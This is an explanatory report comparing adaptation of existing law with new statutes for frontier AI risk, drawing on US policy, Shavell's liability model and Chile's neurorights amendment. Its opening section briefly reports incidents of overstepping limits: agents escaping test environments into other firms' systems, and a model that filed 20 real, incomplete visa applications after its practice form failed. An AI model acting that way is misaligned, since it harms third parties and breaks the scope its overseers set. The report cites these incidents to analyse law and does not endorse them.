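# Adapting existing law or writing new law for frontier AI risks

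## The two routes and how their results can be compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, do scientific work and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A government that wants to limit the dangers of these models can adapt existing law or create a new instrument. In adaptation, judges and regulators interpret existing rights, compensation rules and general statutes to cover the new technology, and the legislature passes nothing. A new instrument is a statute, constitutional amendment or treaty written for a particular technology or its risks.

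In late 2026, American legislators had both routes in front of them. The Trump administration argued that existing liability law would keep AI companies careful, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed statutes written for frontier AI. These statutes all require developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, take measures against those capabilities and publish a safety plan, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026. Congress had proposals of both sorts. On the same day in October, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

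The dangers range widely in size. The largest are the events that American frontier bills call catastrophic, which CSIS puts at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, depending on the bill. All of these bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over an AI system. The incidents that occurred in 2026 were much smaller. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) that broke out of test environments into other companies' systems. OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in this way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another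 case, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August.

### The US administration's preference for existing law

The idea that AI might need little new law predates the present administration's use of it. In 2024, *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, said that courts, agencies and legislatures would work out AI liability over time. A bipartisan House task force followed in December 2024 with principles for Congress. The list in Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* begins with "Identify AI Issue Novelty", which amounts to asking whether AI has created a new problem or changed an old one. The list also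 recommends an incremental approach.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress create no new federal body to make rules for AI and leave oversight to the existing regulators in each sector. It also asked Congress to override some state laws (preemption), including any that would "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm analysis *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that ordinary product liability law already holds manufacturers responsible when a design defect causes harm during foreseeable misuse, so the proposal might remove part of the existing law that applies to AI. The recommendations also warned against "open-ended liability", according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco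 and Serafino, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", and he urged Congress to refuse the labs any exemption. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety between companies, and that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done with AI. Only the bill OpenAI backed comes close to the "blank check" that Bessent described.

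The administration then took a harder tone for a month before softening it. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software vendor Emergent's news page, reports that officials at a 12 November meeting urged agencies to limit, for twelve months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, instead describes an effort to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, so it is uncertain who would benefit. Think tanks had already described both tactics. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) treats liability as a stick that deters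 harm and compensates victims, and immunity as a carrot that a government offers in exchange for audits and disclosure.

The administration relies on voluntary commitments as well as liability. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release. On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) gives the end of the month as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Strictly adapting existing law would not require these commitments. The administration is also trying to keep the states from legislating, and a December 2025 executive order created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws.

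### How courts make law by interpretation

Legislatures write statutes in general words, before anyone knows all the facts the statutes will apply to. Judges built much of the law of torts (civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue) case by case, without statutes. When a new technology causes harm, the injured person's lawyer argues that the facts fall within the words or purpose of an existing rule, and the other side argues that they do not. The judge decides and gives reasons. In common-law countries such as the United States, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it in later cases with similar facts.

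The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates the method with speeding. A carmaker whose brakes failed above the speed limit could not defend itself by saying that the driver had broken the law, because carmakers know that people speed and the misuse was therefore foreseeable. A victim of AI-assisted crime could make the same argument against a developer who foresaw how criminals would use its model. No court had decided a case that way when the firm wrote in March 2026. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, and her claims included a design defect, but the parties settled, so later plaintiffs have no ruling to cite.

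The tort of negligence makes a person or company liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a supermarket leaves spilled oil on the floor for hours and a customer slips on it. Under strict liability, taking reasonable care is no defence. In most American states, for example, a demolition firm must pay if its explosives crack a neighbour's walls, however carefully it worked. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two October 2026 proposals that would apply these standards to AI developers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, while Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

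A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. If a factory's fumes pollute a town's air, the state can ask a court to stop the pollution, and no single resident has to prove an injury. Unfair-practices law is general consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business conduct. The main federal example is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the commission act against an app that promises to delete users' recordings but keeps them.

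The users themselves cannot sue under Section 5 because it contains no private right of action, a provision that lets individuals sue over violations of a statute. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 does contain one. Someone who receives an unlawful automated call can sue the caller and recover $500 per call without proving any loss. Fixed sums like this, called statutory damages, are important when harm is real but hard to measure in money, since few people would hire a lawyer over the actual cost of one unwanted call.

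Courts can also extend constitutional rights by interpretation, though sometimes very slowly. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that police who tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' property had not searched anything. It abandoned that view 39 years later in *Katz v. United States* (1967), protecting a man's call from a public telephone booth, although the wording of the ban had not changed. American constitutional rights mostly restrain the government rather than private companies, whereas some other countries also let people enforce such rights against companies.

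### From reinterpretation to constitutional amendment

Adapting existing law and writing new law are the ends of a range, and much lawmaking falls in between. At the adaptation end, a court reinterprets a rule, as in *Katz*. Next comes agency guidance, in which a regulator explains how it reads the law or recommends good practice. In October 2026, Hoefer reports, the federal standards institute (NIST) and two federal security agencies issued voluntary advice on how developers should handle incidents while training advanced models. Agencies can issue such guidance within weeks. A company can usually ignore it, though a court may later treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required.

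A legislature can go one step further and amend a definition in an old statute. In 2024, Colorado added neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring nervous system activity, to the sensitive data protected by its general privacy act. The act already had duties and an enforcer, so lawmakers did not have to create them. In March, the White House asked Congress to "affirm" that child privacy rules apply to AI services, which would be an even smaller change of this type. The bills by Hawley and Murphy and by Trahan would make larger changes, because they alter what a plaintiff has to prove, though they keep the ordinary lawsuit.

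The options range from reinterpreting existing law, to passing a free-standing statute with its own duties and penalties, as California did for frontier AI in 2025, to amending a constitution. Each step requires wider political agreement than the one before, and a constitutional amendment is the hardest to undo. But a change that is easy to adopt is not always easy to correct. Reinterpretation needs no legislative vote, yet the *Olmstead* rule lasted almost four decades, while a legislature can change its own statute in the next session.

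### Seven tests

A law can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so a fair comparison of the two routes needs several. The first is coverage, or whether the law reached the harm at all, and both routes can fail on it. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable under current law. California already had a statute written for frontier AI when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, but state officials said the breach fell below the severity at which the statute requires a developer to report an incident.

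The two routes can also be compared by how long the law took to act and whether anyone enforced it. Delay runs from when people recognise the harm to the first binding rule or judgment. In California, a year passed between Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and the signing of its milder successor. A statute in force may still go unused, so measuring enforcement means counting cases and penalties and recording who brought them. Enforcement also depends on whether officials understand the technology. Even in its light-handed March framework, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models.

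Whether victims were paid and whether conduct changed are also separate tests. A settlement can compensate one family while the industry carries on as before, and a law may make companies more careful without paying anyone. For risks of mass death, changed conduct is the most important result, because compensation comes too late. It is also the hardest of the seven to establish, because companies change what they do for many reasons. Good evidence compares similar companies or people under different laws, or the same ones before and after a law took effect.

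The two routes can also be compared by their drawbacks. Compliance and litigation cost money, and companies may drop useful products or keep quiet about accidents. The officials who met in November reportedly thought that existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. Legal uncertainty is another drawback. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or how responsibility is divided between the developer and the business that deploys a model.

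The last test is how easily errors were corrected. A court can refine its rule only when someone brings a suitable case, whereas a legislature can act whenever it has the votes. Legislatures also sometimes catch a mistake before enactment. CSIS notes that the vetoed Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement absent from all the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

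### Three precedents

Lawmakers have already had to choose between adapting existing law and writing new law for neural data, genetic information and biometric data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court decided the first case under the amendment, which concerned a consumer headset that records brain signals.

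US courts first handled disputes over people's genes and tissue under older rules on consent, property and privacy. In 2008, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Many states also have their own genetic privacy laws.

Also in 2008, Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans and lets individuals sue for fixed sums. Texas and Washington later passed biometric laws that only the state attorney general can enforce, and other states have relied on general privacy or consumer protection law.

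The three can be compared because the problem is so similar in each. Companies gather information from people's bodies, usually from many people at once and at little cost. Those people often do not know what a company has collected, cannot replace a genome or a fingerprint after a leak, and would struggle to put a figure on their loss. Older law, which judges developed largely for physical injury, theft and broken promises, fits all three awkwardly. Because the harm is so similar, we can learn more from differences in outcome about the law that each place chose.

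The cases also allow different comparisons. Chile provides the first lawsuit under a new right, courts ruled on genetic information both before and after the statutes, and biometric laws can be compared across states at the same time. None of these is a controlled experiment. Illinois was not randomly chosen to have a strict biometric law, and a state that passes such a law may already have had more watchful courts and consumers.

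## Theory: when old law should stretch and when it should be replaced

Legal scholars were debating whether to adapt existing law or write new law long before any government regulated frontier AI, and they developed many of their arguments in response to the internet. The University of Chicago asked Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, to speak about online property at a 1996 symposium on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) argued that the law of cyberspace was not a separate subject.

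His title comes from a remark by Gerhard Casper, a former dean of Chicago's law school, who was proud that it offered no course on "The Law of the Horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. A student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or torts, and would probably understand even a horse case less well than one who had learned the general rules.

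Easterbrook also thought that lawyers knew too little to write good rules for computers. He expected most of their predictions about new technology to be wrong, including his own. They had not settled the law even for the photocopier, a simple and familiar machine. In 1995, a federal appeals court in New York held that a company's researchers had copied journal articles in ways that fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, did not cover. Another federal court had ruled the other way two decades earlier, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on that case. The example weakens his argument a little, because fair use is the sort of general rule he recommends, and twenty years of litigation had not made it clear.

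He mostly advised letting people make their own arrangements, but he accepted some new law. He wanted property rights in internet domain names, which people were then claiming on a first-come basis, and he wanted legislators to clarify any copyright rule that the internet had made unclear. Since drafters make mistakes and interest groups influence statutes, he thought the first version of a rule should be easy to reverse.

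*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ChatGPT and deepfakes. It describes a cycle, going back to the printing press, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. It argues that the resulting special rules protect established companies and discourage experiments, even though general judge-made law could have handled the problems.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He accepted that a specialised subject is worth studying only if it teaches something about law in general, but argued that the internet does, because it exposes facts about the physical world that ordinary rules had implicitly depended on.

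His first example was pornography. A shopkeeper can obey a ban on selling it to children because he can see which customers are children. A website in 1999 couldn't tell children from adults, so the same ban was much harder to obey. Privacy was similar. A shopper would notice if a guard wrote down their name or an employee timed how long they looked at each shelf, and could leave. A website could do all this invisibly, so its customers had no chance to refuse.

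Lessig concluded that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, prices and architecture, by which he meant the physical or technical design of a place. Online, the architecture is software, which programmers can change and governments can push them to change. Lawmakers can therefore sometimes restore the condition that made an old rule work. This is a reason for some laws to target a technology's design, though legislators may write them badly. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material that Congress had written for the internet a year before.

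Easterbrook and Lessig can both be right about different rules. A general rule carries over easily when the facts it depends on still hold. For example, the rule that goods must match their description works for laptops as well as horses. A rule works badly when one of those facts has changed, as with the American hacking statute, which requires intent, now that AI agents can act on their own.

### Four kinds of legal problem

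*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) draws on older technologies to sort the legal problems that follow technical change into four types: a need for special rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete.

Early radio is a good example of a technology that needed special rules. In the 1920s, stations often interfered with one another, and people feared that listeners would soon hear nothing but noise. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which led to the government granting stations exclusive frequencies.

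In vitro fertilisation created legal uncertainty. The word "mother" became ambiguous, because one woman could now provide the egg and another give birth. *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee dispute between a divorced couple over their frozen embryos, produced three different answers. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeals court gave the former spouses joint control. The state supreme court decided that embryos were neither people nor property and balanced the interests of the two sides. The courts reached an answer without a statute, but the couple could not have known it in advance, and it bound only Tennessee.

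In 1893, Congress corrected a judge-made rule on railway injuries after new technology had undermined part of its reasoning. Since 1842, American judges had held that railway workers accepted the risks of the job and so could not sue their employer over an injury, partly on the grounds that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers changed that, because only the companies could install them. Yet only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. The 1893 statute, which applied only to railways, required the safety equipment and took the defence away from companies that did not use it.

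Courts have sometimes fixed such rules themselves. An old rule of evidence admitted a business record only if it was the original or the first permanent copy, which excluded computer printouts. Many judges changed the rule to let them in. Perhaps this was easier because no powerful industry stood to lose.

New laws are especially prone to becoming obsolete. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 compensated copyright owners for copying on digital tape. People soon switched to copying music over the internet, and because Congress had designed the act around tape, the owners received nothing for most of this copying. The reason for granting exclusive use of radio frequencies has also weakened, because engineers have known since the 1940s how several transmitters can share a frequency without interference.

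Legislators often try to avoid these problems with technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm whatever technology people use. Bennett Moses tests the idea on car brakes. A rule that requires anti-lock brakes excludes any better system. A rule that sets a maximum stopping distance lets manufacturers choose their brakes, but it would still exclude a car that stops slowly but avoids collisions by radar. Only a rule as broad as a duty to preserve human life would cover every future invention, and it would give manufacturers almost no guidance.

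Negligence has a milder form of the same weakness. A duty of reasonable care can cover any technology, but companies learn what it requires only as courts decide cases. Bennett Moses concludes that clever drafting cannot solve the problem and that a legal system needs agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep its rules up to date.

### How analogies go wrong

Judges usually extend an old rule by analogy, comparing the new technology to something the rule already covers. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives the example of Aereo, a company that rented each subscriber a small antenna and sent the television broadcasts it received to the subscriber's devices. Aereo compared its service to a home antenna and a digital recorder, both of which courts had allowed. In 2014, the majority of the Supreme Court compared it to cable television and found that the company had infringed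 copyright. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would have put the responsibility on the customers. Each comparison fitted some of the facts, and the choice between them decided the case.

Software has raised a similar question for decades. As Bennett Moses notes, the choice between strict liability and negligence for a faulty medical program can depend on whether a court calls the program a product or a service. An AI model can also resemble a product or a service.

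A lawyer can also ask whether any existing category fits, which makes new legislation look necessary. Crootof and Ard observe that people can describe the same facts as fitting an existing category or as fitting none. Labour advocates want courts to treat ride-hailing drivers as employees, and the companies prefer to call them independent contractors, but someone else could say that they are neither and need a law of their own. People often choose the framing that supports the result they want.

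The clearest case of a harmful analogy is the treatment of submarines as surface warships. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, so a submarine could not sink an enemy merchant ship without first making sure that the passengers and crew were safe. But a submarine was too small to take them aboard and could not safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, yet it still binds the countries that signed. These treaties were new and mentioned submarines explicitly, so new law can contain a bad analogy just as a court ruling can.

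An old rule can also reach too far. Some American courts applied trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with another person's movable property, to spam email. This also created liability for useful programs that gather information from websites.

Crootof and Ard regard analogies as irreplaceable, but they want judges to explain which features of a technology matter for a particular rule, and to reconsider the comparison as the technology and its uses change. Legislators need similar care when they apply precedents from privacy law to frontier AI, since a leaked fingerprint and a mass-casualty attack are very different harms.

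### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Economists ask which kind of law makes a company spend the right amount on safety. The standard framework comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares making companies pay after an accident with requiring precautions beforehand. This is not exactly the choice between adapting old law and writing new law, because a legislature can pass a new liability statute and an agency can apply an old safety act. But the two choices largely overlap for AI, because liability is the main form of adaptation that the US administration proposes, and the frontier AI statutes mostly impose duties in advance.

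Shavell identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better. One is who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own product better than an official does, which favors liability because it leaves the decision to the company. Regulation can work better if officials have information that individual companies lack.

Another factor is whether the company can pay for the harm it may cause. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover that harm. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, because others bear any loss beyond its assets.

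A company may also escape being sued because victims cannot trace an illness to its source, or because the harm is spread so thinly that nobody finds a lawsuit worthwhile. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes how this can deter companies from taking even very cheap precautions. Suppose a company could spend $5 to prevent a certain loss of $500 to a customer, and suing would cost the customer $2,000. The customer will not sue, so the company has no financial reason to spend the $5.

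The last determinant is administrative cost. Liability has an advantage here because courts and lawyers get involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also check companies that never cause harm. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends, on average, a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that victims receive.

### A worked example

Shavell put these ideas into a formal model in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. Society as a whole does best when the company chooses x to minimise:

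x + p(x) × h

Now let y be the company's assets and q the chance that victims sue. The company will choose x to minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term means the company pays for the harm or pays everything it owns, whichever is less. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two sums are equal, and the company will choose the right level of care out of self-interest. Otherwise it may spend too little on care.

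Suppose a frontier developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion would halve that chance. Assume victims would certainly sue and the company is strictly liable.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
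| Expected payment by the company | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The precaution is worthwhile for society, which gains $5 billion for $2 billion. But the company would spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it would refuse if it cared only about money. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had more than $400 billion in assets, measured by what it would still own after the disaster, which could be far less than its value the day before.

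Negligence helps somewhat, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the precaution as part of reasonable care, adopting it would save the company the whole $0.5 billion of expected payments. That is still only a quarter of the precaution's cost, and the company would need more than $200 billion in assets for adopting it to be worthwhile. Negligence also gives a careful company no reason to do less of the risky activity, because the company would bear none of the $5 billion of expected harm that remains even with the precaution.

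Higher damages would not help either. They can make up for a low chance of suit, since doubling the award restores the right incentive if only half of the victims sue. But a company that has already lost everything cannot pay the extra damages. Compulsory insurance could work if insurers could check the precaution and had enough money to pay the claim. Shavell also lists minimum asset requirements, criminal liability and safety regulation as possible responses. Scholars disagree about whether changes to tort law could solve the problem for frontier AI developers.

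Regulation is not always better than liability. Imagine a second company with the same assets and the same 1% chance of an accident, but whose product could do at most $20 billion of harm. For this company, the $2 billion precaution would prevent only $0.1 billion of expected harm. Liability would lead it to skip the precaution, which is the right decision, because it could pay for all the harm. A regulator who could not tell the two companies apart would have to require the precaution from both or from neither. Requiring it from both would be better, with a net gain of $1.1 billion, but a regulator who could tell them apart would require it only from the first company and gain $3 billion.

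In Shavell's model, using both methods is therefore often best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would be without liability, and the threat of lawsuits makes companies with more dangerous products do more than the minimum. If companies can pay for too little of the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. In the example, the regulator would have to rely on the standard alone for the trillion-dollar risk, while ordinary liability would be enough for the smaller one.

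Shavell assumes that courts assess harm and care accurately. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) drops that assumption. If courts make mistakes, companies cannot predict what they will owe, and some will avoid useful activities. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this risk, especially when paired with a safe harbour, a rule that lowers penalties or removes liability for companies that meet the standards. On this account, the unpredictability of general law discourages innovation, which directly counters the claim in *Law Proofing the Future* that special legislation suppresses it. However, if the standard is too weak, a safe harbour removes the incentive to do better.

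### Legislating early or waiting

A legislature that has decided to write a new law must also decide when to write it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) uses the term "pacing problem" for the idea that technology increasingly develops faster than laws and regulations can follow. Acting sooner is not an easy solution because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people do not know enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it may be too widespread to change easily.

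The best argument for early rules is that some harm cannot be undone. Crootof and Ard cite leaded petrol. Its dangers to public health were known in the 1920s, but the industry held off regulation for more than fifty years. Delay can also make a bad design permanent. Manufacturers sold internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites without adequate security, and the owners are unwilling to pay for replacements. In the worked example, if the 1% chance were yearly and the precaution cost $2 billion a year, each year of delay would cost society $3 billion on average.

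The best reply is that caution can also cause deaths, which are harder to count because nobody knows who would otherwise have survived. Further testing of a new cancer drug may prevent fatal side effects, but patients the drug would have helped may die waiting for it. Crootof and Ard suggest that American caution over food irradiation, which kills bacteria, may have had a similar effect.

Waiting lets legislators see which dangers are real before they put time and political effort into them. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole new legal systems for weather modification, but the expected technology never arrived. Early rules may also lock in a mistake. Copyright law written for tape was harmless when it became outdated, but a safety statute that required the wrong tests could use up money and staff for years.

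Crootof and Ard reply that legislators do not have to wait to learn about a product, because a regulator can require companies to test it and disclose the results before it is in wide use, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs. They also think that excessive caution is easier to correct than excessive permissiveness. The maker of a safe product that is wrongly restricted has a strong interest in proving it safe and lobbying for a change, whereas the harm from a dangerous product that is wrongly permitted often falls on a large and scattered public that finds it hard to organise.

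This argument fails when established companies benefit from the rule. A large company that can afford to comply may welcome a requirement that keeps smaller rivals out, and those rivals may not yet exist to object. *Law Proofing the Future* predicts this outcome from special legislation. The two views lead to opposite predictions about who will lobby after a statute passes, and they probably hold for different kinds of rule. A duty to report accidents costs little and is easy to repeal, while a licensing system is harder to undo because licence holders have a reason to defend it. Easterbrook's advice to start with rules that are easy to reverse therefore makes sense even for people who want to legislate early.

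### Where the theories need evidence

A small change in the estimated chance of disaster can reverse the economic argument. In the worked example, the precaution is worth its cost to society only if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, it would prevent $0.5 billion of expected harm for $2 billion. Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so two careful analysts could use Shavell's model and disagree about whether to require the precaution.

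Shavell also judged that societies had broadly chosen well, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious risks to health and the environment. He based this judgement on how well the choices fit the theory, so it does not show that the regulated industries became safer or how companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

The legal theories depend on how institutions work in practice. Easterbrook's argument is strong if courts adapt general rules within a few years, but weak if they take as long as they did with railway injuries. Bennett Moses's confidence in agencies and law reform bodies is justified only if they have the staff and authority to revise old rules. Crootof and Ard's case for precaution depends partly on whether legislatures relax rules that turn out to be too strict.

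## Neurorights: a new constitutional right and its first court case

Neural data is a useful test of these theories because lawmakers acted while few people owned a device that could record it and most of the feared harm was still a prediction. An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small electrical signals that neurons give off, and functional MRI tracks blood flow to the busiest parts of the brain. Implants record in much finer detail. The first patient to receive one from Elon Musk's company Neuralink is paralysed below the shoulders and can control a computer with it.

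Consumers can also buy EEG products from at least thirty companies. Browning (2025), in *Are Technology and the Law on the Same “Wavelength”?*, describes a headband that supposedly triggers lucid dreams, a headset for online dating and a L'Oréal service that used EEG to help customers choose a perfume.

Most of these devices capture only simple indicators, such as attention or sleep stage, according to *Neurotechnology and Privacy* (Kiesow Cortez, 2025). The worry is that companies could later extract more from the recordings they have kept. Researchers have already combined functional MRI with AI to reconstruct images people saw and speech they heard. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked in an interview with KFF Health News what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today.

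### Do brains need rights of their own?

In 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (freedom from unwanted changes to one's sense of self). The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and colleagues made a similar appeal that year. Yuste later listed five rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement and protection from biased algorithms.

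Their argument starts from consent. Someone who wears an EEG headset, unlike someone who fills in a form, doesn't know what information they are handing over, and neither does the company until it has better software. Kiesow Cortez similarly argues that a signal may seem harmless when a company collects it and still support sensitive inferences later. Some devices also stimulate the brain. Courts developed the right to bodily integrity for assaults and medical operations, so it would fit poorly if a device altered someone's mood without injuring them.

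Critics reply that existing rights already cover all this. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, argue that a machine able to read thoughts would be a new threat to the right to privacy but would not change what that right means, just as a new weapon threatens the right to life without changing its meaning. They also object to protecting an organ, because rights belong to whole persons. They quote the German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who warned against mistaking expertise in neuroscience for expertise in regulation. Kiesow Cortez reports that some scholars think the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already covers neural data.

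The critics also object more broadly to the inflation of rights. If every important interest becomes a human right, the label loses some of its force, and courts have to work out how the overlapping rights fit together. A special right can also weaken a general one. Once a constitution singles out brain activity, a company can argue that the drafters meant to give less protection to a diary or a search history, which may be just as revealing. A report for the European Parliament warned that new rights might restrict established ones.

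Ienca and Andorno had anticipated the inflation charge. They accepted that a new right must protect something very important against a common and serious threat without burdening others more than necessary, and argued that theirs met this standard. They also pointed to genetics, where international bodies had written specific protections although general rights to privacy and dignity already existed. Their reply depends on how serious and common the threat is, and the evidence on that is thin. de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, asks whether neural data can be traced to an individual in the way that DNA can.

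Both sides agree that the law should protect people's minds, but they disagree about whether judges will extend existing rights to do so without a prompt from the legislature. A court case in Chile provides some evidence.

### Chile amends its constitution

Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator, began working with Yuste in 2019. The following year, he and four other senators introduced bills for a constitutional amendment and an ordinary statute to fill in the details. The amendment went first to a Senate committee on the challenges of the future (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024).

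The senators wanted to put Yuste's five rights into the constitution. Legislators found words such as "mind" and "thought" too hard to define, so the version that became law in October 2021 was much shorter and contained no list of rights. It added a final paragraph to Article 19, number 1, which already protected life and physical and mental integrity. The new paragraph's first sentence requires science and technology to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second requires the legislature to regulate their use on people and to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it.

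The final Senate vote on the new paragraph was 39 to 0, and the lower house approved it 143 to 0 with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take this as a sign that Congress had not debated it properly. They consider the paragraph redundant because number 4 of the same article already protected privacy and personal data, and ordinary statutes covered sensitive data, medical consent and research on human beings.

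The second bill was supposed to supply the regulation the amendment called for. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) describes the bill's definitions, prohibitions and limits on what a person could consent to. Doctors objected strongly. The bill defined neurotechnology so broadly that it could have covered electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. It also prohibited use on patients who could not consent, including unconscious stroke patients and some of those who could benefit most from a device that lets them communicate.

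The bill has not passed. *AI and Neurotechnology Regulation in Chile*, by Arriagada-Bruneau, Wajnerman and López-Silva, describes it as still under discussion in the lower house, and Belisario and colleagues think it is unlikely to be revived. Congress has also approved a delay to Chile's general data protection reform until October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The government wants the new data protection agency to use the time to settle how it will apply the law. Five years after the amendment, Chile has a constitutional provision on brain data but no statute to implement it and no working data protection agency.

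### Girardi v. Emotiv

The amendment's sponsor brought the first case. Girardi, who had by then left the Senate, bought a wireless EEG headset called Insight from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it on 21 March 2022. Its sensors provide information about the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

Girardi accepted Emotiv's terms when he opened an account and again when he installed the software. Because he had chosen the free licence instead of the paid one, he could not export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud. He complained that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance, reidentification and the sale or reuse of his brain data. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account.

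He brought an *acción de protección*, an urgent claim that lets people in Chile enforce constitutional rights directly, including against a private company. He relied on the Article 19 rights to integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He asked the court to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy, stop selling Insight in Chile until it had done so, and delete his data.

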